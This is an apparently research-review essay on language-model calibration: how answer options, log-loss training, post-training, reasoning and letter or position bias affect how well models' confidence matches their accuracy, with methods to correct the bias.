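They concluded that the models were poorly calibrated. Their main model was UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. The 3-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 77% and an ECE of 0.095 on one group of tests, and an accuracy of 44% and an ECE of 0.222 on a harder test covering many subjects. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. These ECEs count every option, so on four-option questions the ECE for the top answer alone would be roughly twice as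 large.

Format alone can't explain the contrast with Kadavath and colleagues' results. The largest version of UnifiedQA had only 11 billion parameters, and its extra training may have pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The 3-billion-parameter T5 without this training was also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.231 on the first group of tests, but it answered only 31% of the questions correctly.

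Jiang and colleagues also give an example in which rewording the correct option greatly changed its probability. The question described a man who had practised for his driving test for months and asked whether he was excited, careless or devoted. Replacing the correct option, "devoted", with the near-synonym "dedicated" raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94, while "dedication" got 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11. These figures add up to more than 1, so they can't come from a single probability distribution over replies. The researchers may have rescaled each one against the competing options.

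To reduce the effect of wording, Jiang and colleagues translated each option into German and back to produce paraphrases, then added the probabilities of the five most frequent ones. They applied this to a version of UnifiedQA that they had already trained to be better calibrated. The ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.051 on the first group of tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on the harder test, with almost no change in accuracy.

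Adjusting the temperature worked better on the harder test, where it lowered the ECE from 0.144 to 0.075. This suggests that most of the remaining error was general overconfidence and a smaller part was competition between wordings, although five machine-made paraphrases can't cover every way of giving an answer. Some failures clearly had a cause other than competing wordings. On a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a probability of about 1 and "photosynthesis" about 0, and "photosynthesis" has no common synonym that could have taken some of its probability.

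### Removing the options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compared open and multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using six assistants from 2024 or earlier. The open version gave only the question. The multiple-choice version added the correct answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini, in random order, with a guarantee that one of the four was correct.

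In both versions, the model wrote its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The options had no letters, so the experiment tests how showing options affects stated confidence, not how well letter probabilities are calibrated.

| Model | Accuracy, open | ECE, open | Accuracy, with options | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 |
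| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 0.799 | 44.6% | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 0.799 | 45.6% | 0.367 |

Giving the models answer options improved the calibration of every one. GPT-4o went from badly overconfident to almost perfectly calibrated, while Llama 3 8B was still wrong far more often than its stated confidence implied. Calibration also improved more on questions about people than on questions about places. Averaged over the six models, the ECE fell from 0.72 to 0.22 for people and from 0.64 to 0.32 for places.

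Some of the rise in accuracy comes from guessing. If GPT-4o answered 35.1% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would get about 51% right. The same calculation gives about 29% for Llama 3 8B. Both models scored much higher, so they must also have identified correct answers they could not produce, or ruled out implausible ones.

Chhikara argues that the larger models were more easily distracted by wrong options. Among the questions where adding options changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, 8% went from right to wrong for GPT-4o and about 4% for Llama 3 8B. But GPT-4o had many more correct answers to lose. Of the open questions it had got right, GPT-4o got about 9% wrong when given options, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the smaller model was more easily distracted.

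### Whether options make a model less confident

The published averages don't support the explanation that options reduce ECE by lowering models' stated confidence, though seeing plausible alternatives might be expected to have that effect.

Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so accuracy plus ECE is the highest possible mean confidence. Chhikara does not report these figures, so the table below is an inference from the results above.

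| Model | Highest possible mean confidence, open | Highest possible mean confidence, with options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.82 |

If all the calibration errors were overconfidence, GPT-4o's mean confidence was only 0.03 lower with options, while its accuracy was 0.38 higher, so higher accuracy would account for more than nine-tenths of the improvement in its ECE. The models seem to have reported a confidence of about 0.8 with or without options, and GPT-4o was well calibrated with options mainly because it then answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly.

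This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption. GPT-4o's mean confidence with options was at least 0.70 (its accuracy minus its ECE), so it fell by at most 0.10. GPT-4o also left 7.9% of the open questions unanswered. If the ECE excluded these, its mean confidence on open questions could have been as high as 0.83 and the fall as large as 0.13, still far less than the rise in accuracy. The calculation is less reliable for Gemma 2, which left a third of the open questions unanswered.

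The prompts may have helped keep stated confidence steady. Both contained the same six solved examples with the same confidence scores, four of which were between 66 and 91. A model that imitated these scores would report similar confidence with or without options. The result might therefore differ with another prompt, or with letter probabilities instead of stated confidence.

Models' behavior provides some evidence for the more modest interpretation. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a game in which a model can answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate, and the goal is to get as many right answers as possible between them. Eleven models played, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters used multiple-choice and short-answer versions of both SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

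On the GPQA questions, the models tended to attempt too many questions that they would get wrong, especially when they had no answer options. The report suggests, as one possible explanation, that options may trigger a strong "know that you don't know" signal. However, deciding whether to answer is a different measure from calibration, because a model could report the same confidence in both formats but require more confidence before answering in one of them.

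The game also shows why better results with options don't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. Eight of the eleven models improved their accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice GPQA, compared with two on open SimpleQA. But a model that changes its mind and guesses still has at least a 25% chance of being right when there are four options, and almost none on an open factual question. The differences between formats were much smaller when the experimenters measured how well each decision to delegate matched whether the model had previously got the question right. Most models did better than chance on all four sets of questions.

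### Which tasks suit which format

The 2026 evidence on formats covers newer models, but the three studies described here measure accuracy and not calibration. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the lettered format with separate scoring on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. For separate scoring, they left the options out of the prompt, computed the length-normalized likelihood of each one, and chose the highest. These are the average accuracies with no solved examples:

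| Test | What it asks for | Lettered | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Science answers | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science answers | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts combined with reasoning | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of a scene | 34.4% | 70.8% |
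| PIQA | The right way to do a physical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | The word that fits a blank | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Lettered options suit questions that require comparing the options. A question such as "Which of these is a renewable energy source?" makes little sense without them. Scoring each answer separately suits tasks where the answer continues the text. If a passage describes a man putting bread in a toaster, a model can judge how likely he is to take out the toast next in much the same way as it predicts any other text. Lee and colleagues suggest that this similarity to training explains the result. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps, but the less suitable format often still did much worse.

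They also tried to choose the better format for each question. Rules based on grammar, such as using separate scoring whenever an option completes a sentence, usually gave lower accuracy than using the better format for the whole test. The average loss on OpenBookQA was 17 percentage points. A classifier trained on the models' own successes and failures did better, with average gains of 6 to 7 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande.

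Those gains may be misleading, because the classifier's input included the position of the correct option. If a model favours certain letters, that position helps to predict whether the lettered format will succeed, but nobody knows it when asking a real question. The comparison between whole tests doesn't have this problem and is better evidence about which format to use.

A format can be more accurate without being better calibrated. Lee and colleagues' comparison also changes both the form of the answer and whether the model sees the options, so it can't show how the models would do if they saw all the options but had to write one out.

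In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that answers a question correctly in one format also does so in others. They rewrote 11,842 items from six tests as multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They kept only items that had a single correct answer and could be answered without seeing the options, which makes the comparison fairer than deleting the options from any question.

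GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, answered 48% of the items correctly when they came with options and 27% when they were open questions. It solved 77% in at least one of the four formats but only 12% in all four. The 77% includes lucky guesses, especially on the true/false versions, but the 12% figure still shows that success in one format does not reliably predict success in another. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 90% in at least one format and 26% in all four.

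Training can make a model better at choosing between options without making it better at answering open questions. When Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B further on multiple-choice questions alone, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, while its accuracy on open questions stayed at 27%. If a model's confidence stayed the same when the options were removed, as it roughly did in Chhikara's experiment, a fall in accuracy from 48% to 27% would add 21 percentage points to its overconfidence.

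The gap between formats is also large for recent commercial models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science. Models chose from four options in one version, and in the other they saw no options and had to write a program to compute the answer, which counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% and 49.6%.

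Ran and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations for the gap. They corrected for guessing by rescaling accuracy so that the 25% expected by chance became zero, which lowered GPT-5.5's score with options to 73.5%. They also accepted computed answers within 20% of the reference value, which raised its score without options to 53.0%. Finally, they removed problems with faulty answer keys. The remaining gap ranged from 12 to 27 points across six models. Having to write a program may explain part of the gap for the weaker models, but Ran and colleagues found that stronger ones did about equally well on another set of problems whether they wrote programs or answered in prose.

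The models' replies show how answer options can lead a model to the correct answer despite a wrong calculation. When a model's program gave an answer far from the correct one, the model often computed the same wrong value in its multiple-choice reply and then picked the nearest option. In some replies, the model stated that its computed value was not among the options.

Calibrated confidence in a lettered answer is the chance that the chosen option is correct, whether or not the calculation behind it was sound, so these rescues count as successes. If GPT-5.5 were perfectly calibrated on the multiple-choice version, its mean confidence would be about 0.80. Anyone who took that as its confidence in its calculations would overestimate their accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

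## Why training on text can produce calibrated answers

Training rewards a base model only for predicting the next token of existing text, not for reporting its chance of being right. The good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found on questions with lettered answer options therefore needs an explanation.

The usual explanation is that training minimizes a loss that is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A simple correction to a miscalibrated model's probabilities could lower its loss, so a well-trained model should have no miscalibration that such a correction would fix. When a question has lettered options, the next token is the answer, so calibrated token probabilities give calibrated answers.

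### Log loss and the true frequency

Pretraining minimizes the log loss, also called cross-entropy. When the text continues with a token to which the model gave probability q, the loss is −ln q. Suppose the training text contains many quiz questions that the model finds equally hard, and the letter it considers likeliest is the printed answer to 70% of them. If the model always gives that letter probability q, and the other letters count as a single outcome, its average loss is

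$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1 - q)$$

If an answer is correct 70% of the time and a model gives it probability q, the expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The slope of this function is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611. The loss rises to 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.765 at q = 0.9 and 1.389 at q = 0.99, so extreme overconfidence is penalized especially heavily. Expected log loss is lowest at the true probability whatever that probability is, which makes log loss a proper score, like the Brier score.

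Unlike training on text, rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it overconfident. If a correct answer earns one point and the likeliest letter is right 70% of the time, always choosing that letter earns an average of 0.7 points per question. Choosing it 70% of the time and another letter the rest of the time earns at most 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training on that reward therefore pushes q, the probability the model gives the likeliest letter, towards 1, even though the letter is still right only 70% of the time.

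### Corrections that training should already have made

A model with the lowest possible loss would be calibrated, but no real model reaches that loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a much weaker condition is enough, namely that adjusting the model's final predictions, based only on those predictions, cannot lower the loss much.

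For example, if a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, changing every 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the average log loss on those answers from 0.765 to 0.611, without any new knowledge about the questions. This kind of change can't reduce the loss of a perfectly calibrated model, however inaccurate the model is.

Błasiok and colleagues proved a version of this for squared loss on yes/no outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct:

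$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le \mathrm{pGap} \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}$$

pGap is the largest reduction in the Brier score that any gradual adjustment of the confidences could achieve. The smooth calibration error, smCE, measures miscalibration without sorting answers into bins. If a model always reports 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, smCE is 0.2 and pGap is 0.04. A similar result holds for log loss.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that it should, because a few extra layers could carry out the adjustment, and the developers of a leading model would not leave such an easy improvement unused. They give logistic regression as an example where this fails. This simple statistical model minimizes log loss but can fit only one shape of curve. On data whose true probabilities jump from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, it is badly miscalibrated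 because it can't represent the necessary adjustment.

The same reasoning may explain why the older image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident. Those classifiers were trained until they fitted a small dataset almost perfectly, so their loss on the training data no longer reflected their loss on new data. Language models learn from so much text that the two losses stay close.

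*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured which temperature minimized a language model's loss when its output came from different depths of the network. The best temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 when the later layers were cut off, but about 1.00 at the full depth used in training. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so adjusting the temperature would not have reduced the loss at full depth. Other corrections could still have helped, and the experiment only measured prediction of ordinary and mathematical text.

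Small errors also add little to the loss. In the quiz example, a confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.70 raises the log loss by only 0.006, compared with 0.154 for a confidence of 0.90. Quiz questions are a small part of the training text, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove an error of that size. The argument is therefore a stronger explanation of why base models avoid large calibration errors than of why they would avoid small ones.

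### From letters to free answers

When a question has lettered answers, the model can correct its confidence by changing one set of next-token probabilities. An open-ended question is harder, because the model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to such questions by grouping answers with the same meaning. They defined the model's confidence as the total probability of its largest group, which they estimated as the group's share of 50 sampled answers.

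A model's possible responses can be grouped by the answer they express. A correction can then raise or lower the probability of every wording in the most probable group, by an amount that depends only on the group's total probability. A model is provably perfectly calibrated on these groups exactly when no such correction lowers its loss. For instance, if a model is 70% confident but right 60% of the time, the correction makes every wording of its most probable answer less likely.

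A model that writes one token at a time has to begin this correction with its first token. Suppose that it would answer a question about a capital city as follows, with a total confidence of 0.70 in Paris, and that the correct confidence is 0.60:

| First token | Probability | Chance that the full answer means Paris | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 |
| "It's" | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
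| "Rome" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

After "It's", the model would also have to lower the chance of an answer meaning Paris from 0.67 to 0.56. It can make these changes only if it can tell, before writing anything, which answer each opening is likely to lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect good calibration when a base model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct.

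Multiple-choice questions with lettered options meet this condition automatically if the model begins its reply with the letter, because its distribution over answers is then its next-token distribution.

The argument for free-form answers is only partly proved. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would be useful, and that a small addition to the network could make the corrections if it had access to the right predictions. They assume that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn.

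### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training that does not use a proper loss can break this calibration. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions came from two trivia and factual datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. The prompts contained five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, written reasoning followed by an answer. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

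Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The similar results for words and sentences support the theory, because a full sentence allows many more wordings of the same answer.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and one trained on example replies were better calibrated than a third that was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training on example replies uses log loss, which is proper, while the DPO loss is not a proper loss for predicting answers.

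Nakkiran and colleagues write in the abstract of the later conference version that "instruction-tuning procedures systematically break this calibration". This claim is broader than the theory, under which a model trained on examples with log loss can remain calibrated. A model trained in other ways can also be calibrated for reasons outside the theory, so a well-calibrated assistant would not refute it.

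Indirect evidence also suggests that base models keep useful confidence information on multiple-choice questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version without an answer key. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, this reduced the ECE of DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat from 0.266 to 0.017, close to the 0.018 achieved by fitting a temperature with the answer key. The correction could hardly have worked so well if the base model's confidence had been badly wrong.

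Written reasoning made base models underconfident on the mathematics problems, although the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately. This is partly because the experiment defined confidence as the share of sampled solutions that reach the most common answer. If 60% of the solutions reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is right. If that happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 1. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

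Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had already found that post-training and reasoning could harm calibration. Explaining those results is a weaker test of their theory than predicting something new, so they also measured the theory's condition directly. For five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small set of added weights to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of final answers the original model would give.

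Across the five models and three answer styles, models whose answers were harder to predict also had larger calibration errors. Most of the badly calibrated cases involved reasoning, so the correlation could partly reflect some other effect of reasoning. The result is more convincing because of one exception: the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had trouble predicting its own full-sentence answers and was poorly calibrated on them, although no reasoning was involved. Still, the correlation is based on only 15 data points from one family of models on one dataset.

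### Where the argument is weak

Strictly, the theory applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text. Exam questions are a small and atypical part of that text, and a test may use an unusual layout. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that large training collections are varied enough for models to behave as if they had trained on the test distribution. This is plausible for common quiz formats, but it is an additional assumption.

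For the answers to be calibrated, the training text must also be correct. Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so if a false belief is common enough, a model with calibrated next-token predictions will favor a false statement. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behavior on TruthfulQA, whose questions cover common misconceptions. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA with lettered options. This may be because a prompt laid out like an exam resembles text in which the printed answers are usually correct. The theory doesn't specify how closely a test must resemble the training text, so failures are hard to predict.

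Solved examples may help calibration because a series of questions followed by correct letters looks like a quiz with its answer key. This would fit the improvement that Kadavath and colleagues saw with five examples. But Nakkiran and colleagues used five examples in every experiment, so their results don't show how well base models are calibrated without solved examples.

Good calibration on average does not guarantee good calibration in each subject. Suppose a test has equal numbers of history and law questions, and a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to its answer on every one. If it gets 90% right in history and 70% in law, its overall ECE is zero.

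The training argument can also cover this case. Raising the confidence to 0.9 in history and lowering it to 0.7 in law would cut the average log loss by about 0.03, so a model that can easily tell the subjects apart should make that change. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a general version of this, known as multicalibration. For each group, the model must be able to recognise the group's questions and predict its own answers to them. Law and history questions should be easy to recognise, but a group such as "questions with a subtly misleading option" may not be.

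More training doesn't always improve calibration. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, followed small GPT-2 models through training and found that calibration could get worse along the way, especially on text unlike the training data, so the final version of a model was not always the most reliable. This is consistent with the theorem, since a correction exists for such a model, but it weakens the assumption that training will always find it.

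### Calibrated models still make errors

Calibration does not prevent errors. If a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates equal probability, it is calibrated, but any date it names will almost certainly be wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this idea to argue that base models must make errors even if their training text contains none. Their argument for calibration resembles that of Błasiok and colleagues. They take all the statements that a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the total probability the model gives them with their total frequency in the training text. If the total probability is 0.8 and the total frequency is 0.7, scaling down the model's probabilities for that group would lower the loss. The two totals should therefore be almost equal for a well-trained model. This check uses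 a single threshold, so passing it is much easier than having an ECE of zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) links the error rate on facts that follow no pattern to the share of those facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the argument, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is not calibrated in this sense because it fails to reproduce the training text.

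Multiple-choice questions usually have no "I don't know" option. For C options with exactly one correct, Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) \times m$$

Here m is the lowest error rate any model of the same type could achieve when using a probability threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones, if half the answers are right. If no such model can do better than chance, m is 0.5, and the error rate on four-option questions is at least 0.75, the same as for blind guessing. If m is 0.1, the minimum is 0.15. Calibration does not appear in the formula, so it can't lower this minimum and can only ensure that the model's confidence reflects the errors.

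Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' grading then encourages models to guess overconfidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty in the question, such as losing nine points for a wrong answer when a right one earns one point. Answering would then be worthwhile only if the model's confidence were above 0.9.

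### What happens inside the network

The loss explains why a network might learn to adjust its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified one way networks do this, through "entropy neurons" in the last layer. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens.

Just before a model computes its token scores, a normalization step rescales its internal state to a standard size. Entropy neurons add to the state in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores. This makes the state larger, so the normalization shrinks the parts that determine the scores. The effect is like raising the temperature. Halving token scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, lowers the top probability from 0.61 to 0.43 but leaves the order unchanged.

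Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by fixing individual neurons at their average activity. When they also held the normalization constant, the effect of six entropy neurons on the loss became much smaller, while the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons hardly changed. One entropy neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident mistakes. In repeated passages, where the model is normally very confident, limiting this neuron's activity cut the entropy of its predictions by up to 70%.

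Researchers have found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B. They also found neurons that move the model's probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency, which is a sensible prediction when the context gives little information. The experiments measured next-token prediction on ordinary text and used entropy and loss as proxies for calibration, so they don't show how much the neurons affect ECE on exam questions.

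Entropy neurons can't be the whole explanation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studied GPT-2 models retrained to work without normalization, which disables these neurons' effect on confidence. The models were overconfident, but losing that effect did not fully explain why. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions share most of their entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But post-training could still change when the neurons are active.

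Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) found in *Calibration Across Layers* that several open models first settled on an answer to MMLU questions and then adjusted their confidence in the upper layers. Changing the internal state along a few directions lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) without reducing accuracy. This suggests that those models' calibration could still be easily corrected on MMLU, whereas the training argument implies that a fully trained base model would have no such easy correction left on familiar questions.

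The last layers don't improve calibration in every case. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, which mostly tested post-trained models, LLaMA 3's calibration improved with depth in English, but in most other languages it was better a few layers before the end than at the final layer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that the gap between the two highest token scores stayed small through the first 85% of the layers and then grew sharply. This late growth rarely produced confident factual errors in base models, but it did so in thousands of cases after post-training.

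A network can contain information about its uncertainty that has little influence on its output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found patterns in a model's internal state that tracked the entropy of its next-token probabilities, but pushing the state along those patterns barely changed the entropy. Finding a confidence signal inside a model therefore does not show that the signal controls the model's confidence.

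## How letters and option order shift the probabilities

Answering with a letter avoids splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer, but it adds another source of error, which researchers call selection bias. A model can favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of the option's content.

A model with selection bias still takes the options into account but adds a preference for, say, A. This is different from a failure of symbol binding, which is the ability to connect each option to its letter. A model that lacks this ability might be able to tell that the answer is Paris but not that Paris is option C.

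Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, measured symbol binding by showing models 100 four-option science questions in all 24 orders. They scored each model by how often it gave its most common answer to a question. A model that always picks the same option scores 100%, and one that always picks the same letter scores 25%. GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Random guessing would score about 35%, because some option would come up more often by chance, so GPT-2 was probably repeating a letter.

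Whether lettered options helped depended largely on symbol binding, a model's ability to link each letter to its option. On the full set of science questions, GPT-3 got 41.4% right with lettered options and 57.4% with the best method of scoring each option separately. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, answered much more consistently when the options were reordered, and it got 83.0% right with lettered options and 65.6% with separate scoring.

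Averaging a model's probabilities over several option orders can show whether it still uses the options' content. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, damaged Qwen3-0.6B by storing its weights less precisely. With 4 bits per weight, the model chose A 78% of the time, but averaging over four orders raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%. With 3 bits, it chose A 87% of the time, and averaging left its accuracy at 26.0%, close to chance. At that precision, the model had lost either its knowledge or the connection between options and letters.

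### Letters or positions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on MMLU and two other question sets. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same letter on every MMLU question, which would not affect a model without selection bias. LLaMA 30B got 68.2% right when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 did best with C, at 74.2%, and worst with D, at 60.9%. Models trained on the same text often preferred different letters, so the frequency of each letter in the training text can't fully explain the bias.

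Because A normally comes first, a preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for the first position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two by either shuffling the letters (a list might run B, D, A, C) or removing them. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters was 5.5 points with the usual list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. They concluded that the letters were the main cause. However, without letters the model also had to answer with an option's full text, which could explain part of the drop.

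Later results point to position instead. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options from legal tests without the questions, and found that position mattered more than the letters. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which used lists of up to 160 options, models favoured early options even when the numbering ran backwards. The main cause probably depends on the model and the task.

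### Why order matters most for close calls

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) looked for the best and worst option order for each question. GPT-4 got 57% of abstract algebra questions right in the original order, 80% in the best orders and 27% in the worst. They chose these orders knowing the correct answers, so the range shows how many questions reordering could affect, not how much accuracy would vary in an ordinary test.

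Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found support for this in 41 open models on 12 tests. The gap between the two highest letter probabilities predicted which answers would change with the order, with a median AUROC of 0.85. It also predicted changes among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the result doesn't merely reflect accuracy.

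### The bias in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, also moved the correct answer to each letter in turn on MMLU. The table compares their results with those of Zheng and colleagues (2023). The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters. The models were given no solved examples and answered without reasoning first.

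| Model | Year of study | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 2023 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2026 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2026 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 3.6 |

The bias is smaller in the best recent models, but size doesn't reliably remove it. DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, has a spread of 6.6 points, larger than that of Qwen3-8B.

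The prompt can affect the bias more than the choice of model does. Adding five solved examples increased the spread from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, perhaps because certain letters were the answer more often in the examples. The bias can also be much worse in languages other than English. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a spread of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

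In some newer commercial models, reordering the options makes little difference beyond the models' ordinary randomness. Ok and colleagues tested three such models on 535 MMLU questions, comparing reordering the options with repeating the question unchanged. Reordering changed 1.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and repetition changed 1.7%. The figures were 6.7% and 6.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 21.0% and 16.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Order had a clear effect only on Luna. A conservative test found no letter preference in any of the three.

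### Removing a letter preference

Suppose that a question has two options and that their content alone would lead a model to give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model also has a prior preference for the letters, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Zheng and colleagues assume that these multiply:

$$P(\text{letter } i) = \frac{\text{prior}_i \times \text{content}_i}{\sum_j \text{prior}_j \times \text{content}_j}$$

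Here content_i is the probability that the option at letter i would get from its content alone. The better option's probability is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 0.78, when it is at A and 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 0.61, when it is at B.

Averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), over both orders removes the preference. The content contributes 0.85 to the log-odds, and the letter adds 0.41 in one order and subtracts it in the other. The resulting log-odds are 1.25 and 0.44, and their average is 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. With more than two options, the researcher rotates the list until every option has appeared at every letter, averages each option's log probability, exponentiates the averages, and rescales them to sum to 1.

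The plain average of 0.78 and 0.61 is 0.69, almost the same as the 0.7 from averaging the log-odds. But if the prior for A were 0.95, the two probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.11. Their plain average would be only 0.54, while averaging the log-odds would still give 0.7.

Another approach estimates the prior from an input with no content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. The model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Dividing each label's probability on a real input by its probability when the input is "N/A" corrects for this preference. In the example with two options, dividing 0.78 by 0.6 and 0.22 by 0.4, then rescaling, gives 0.7 again.

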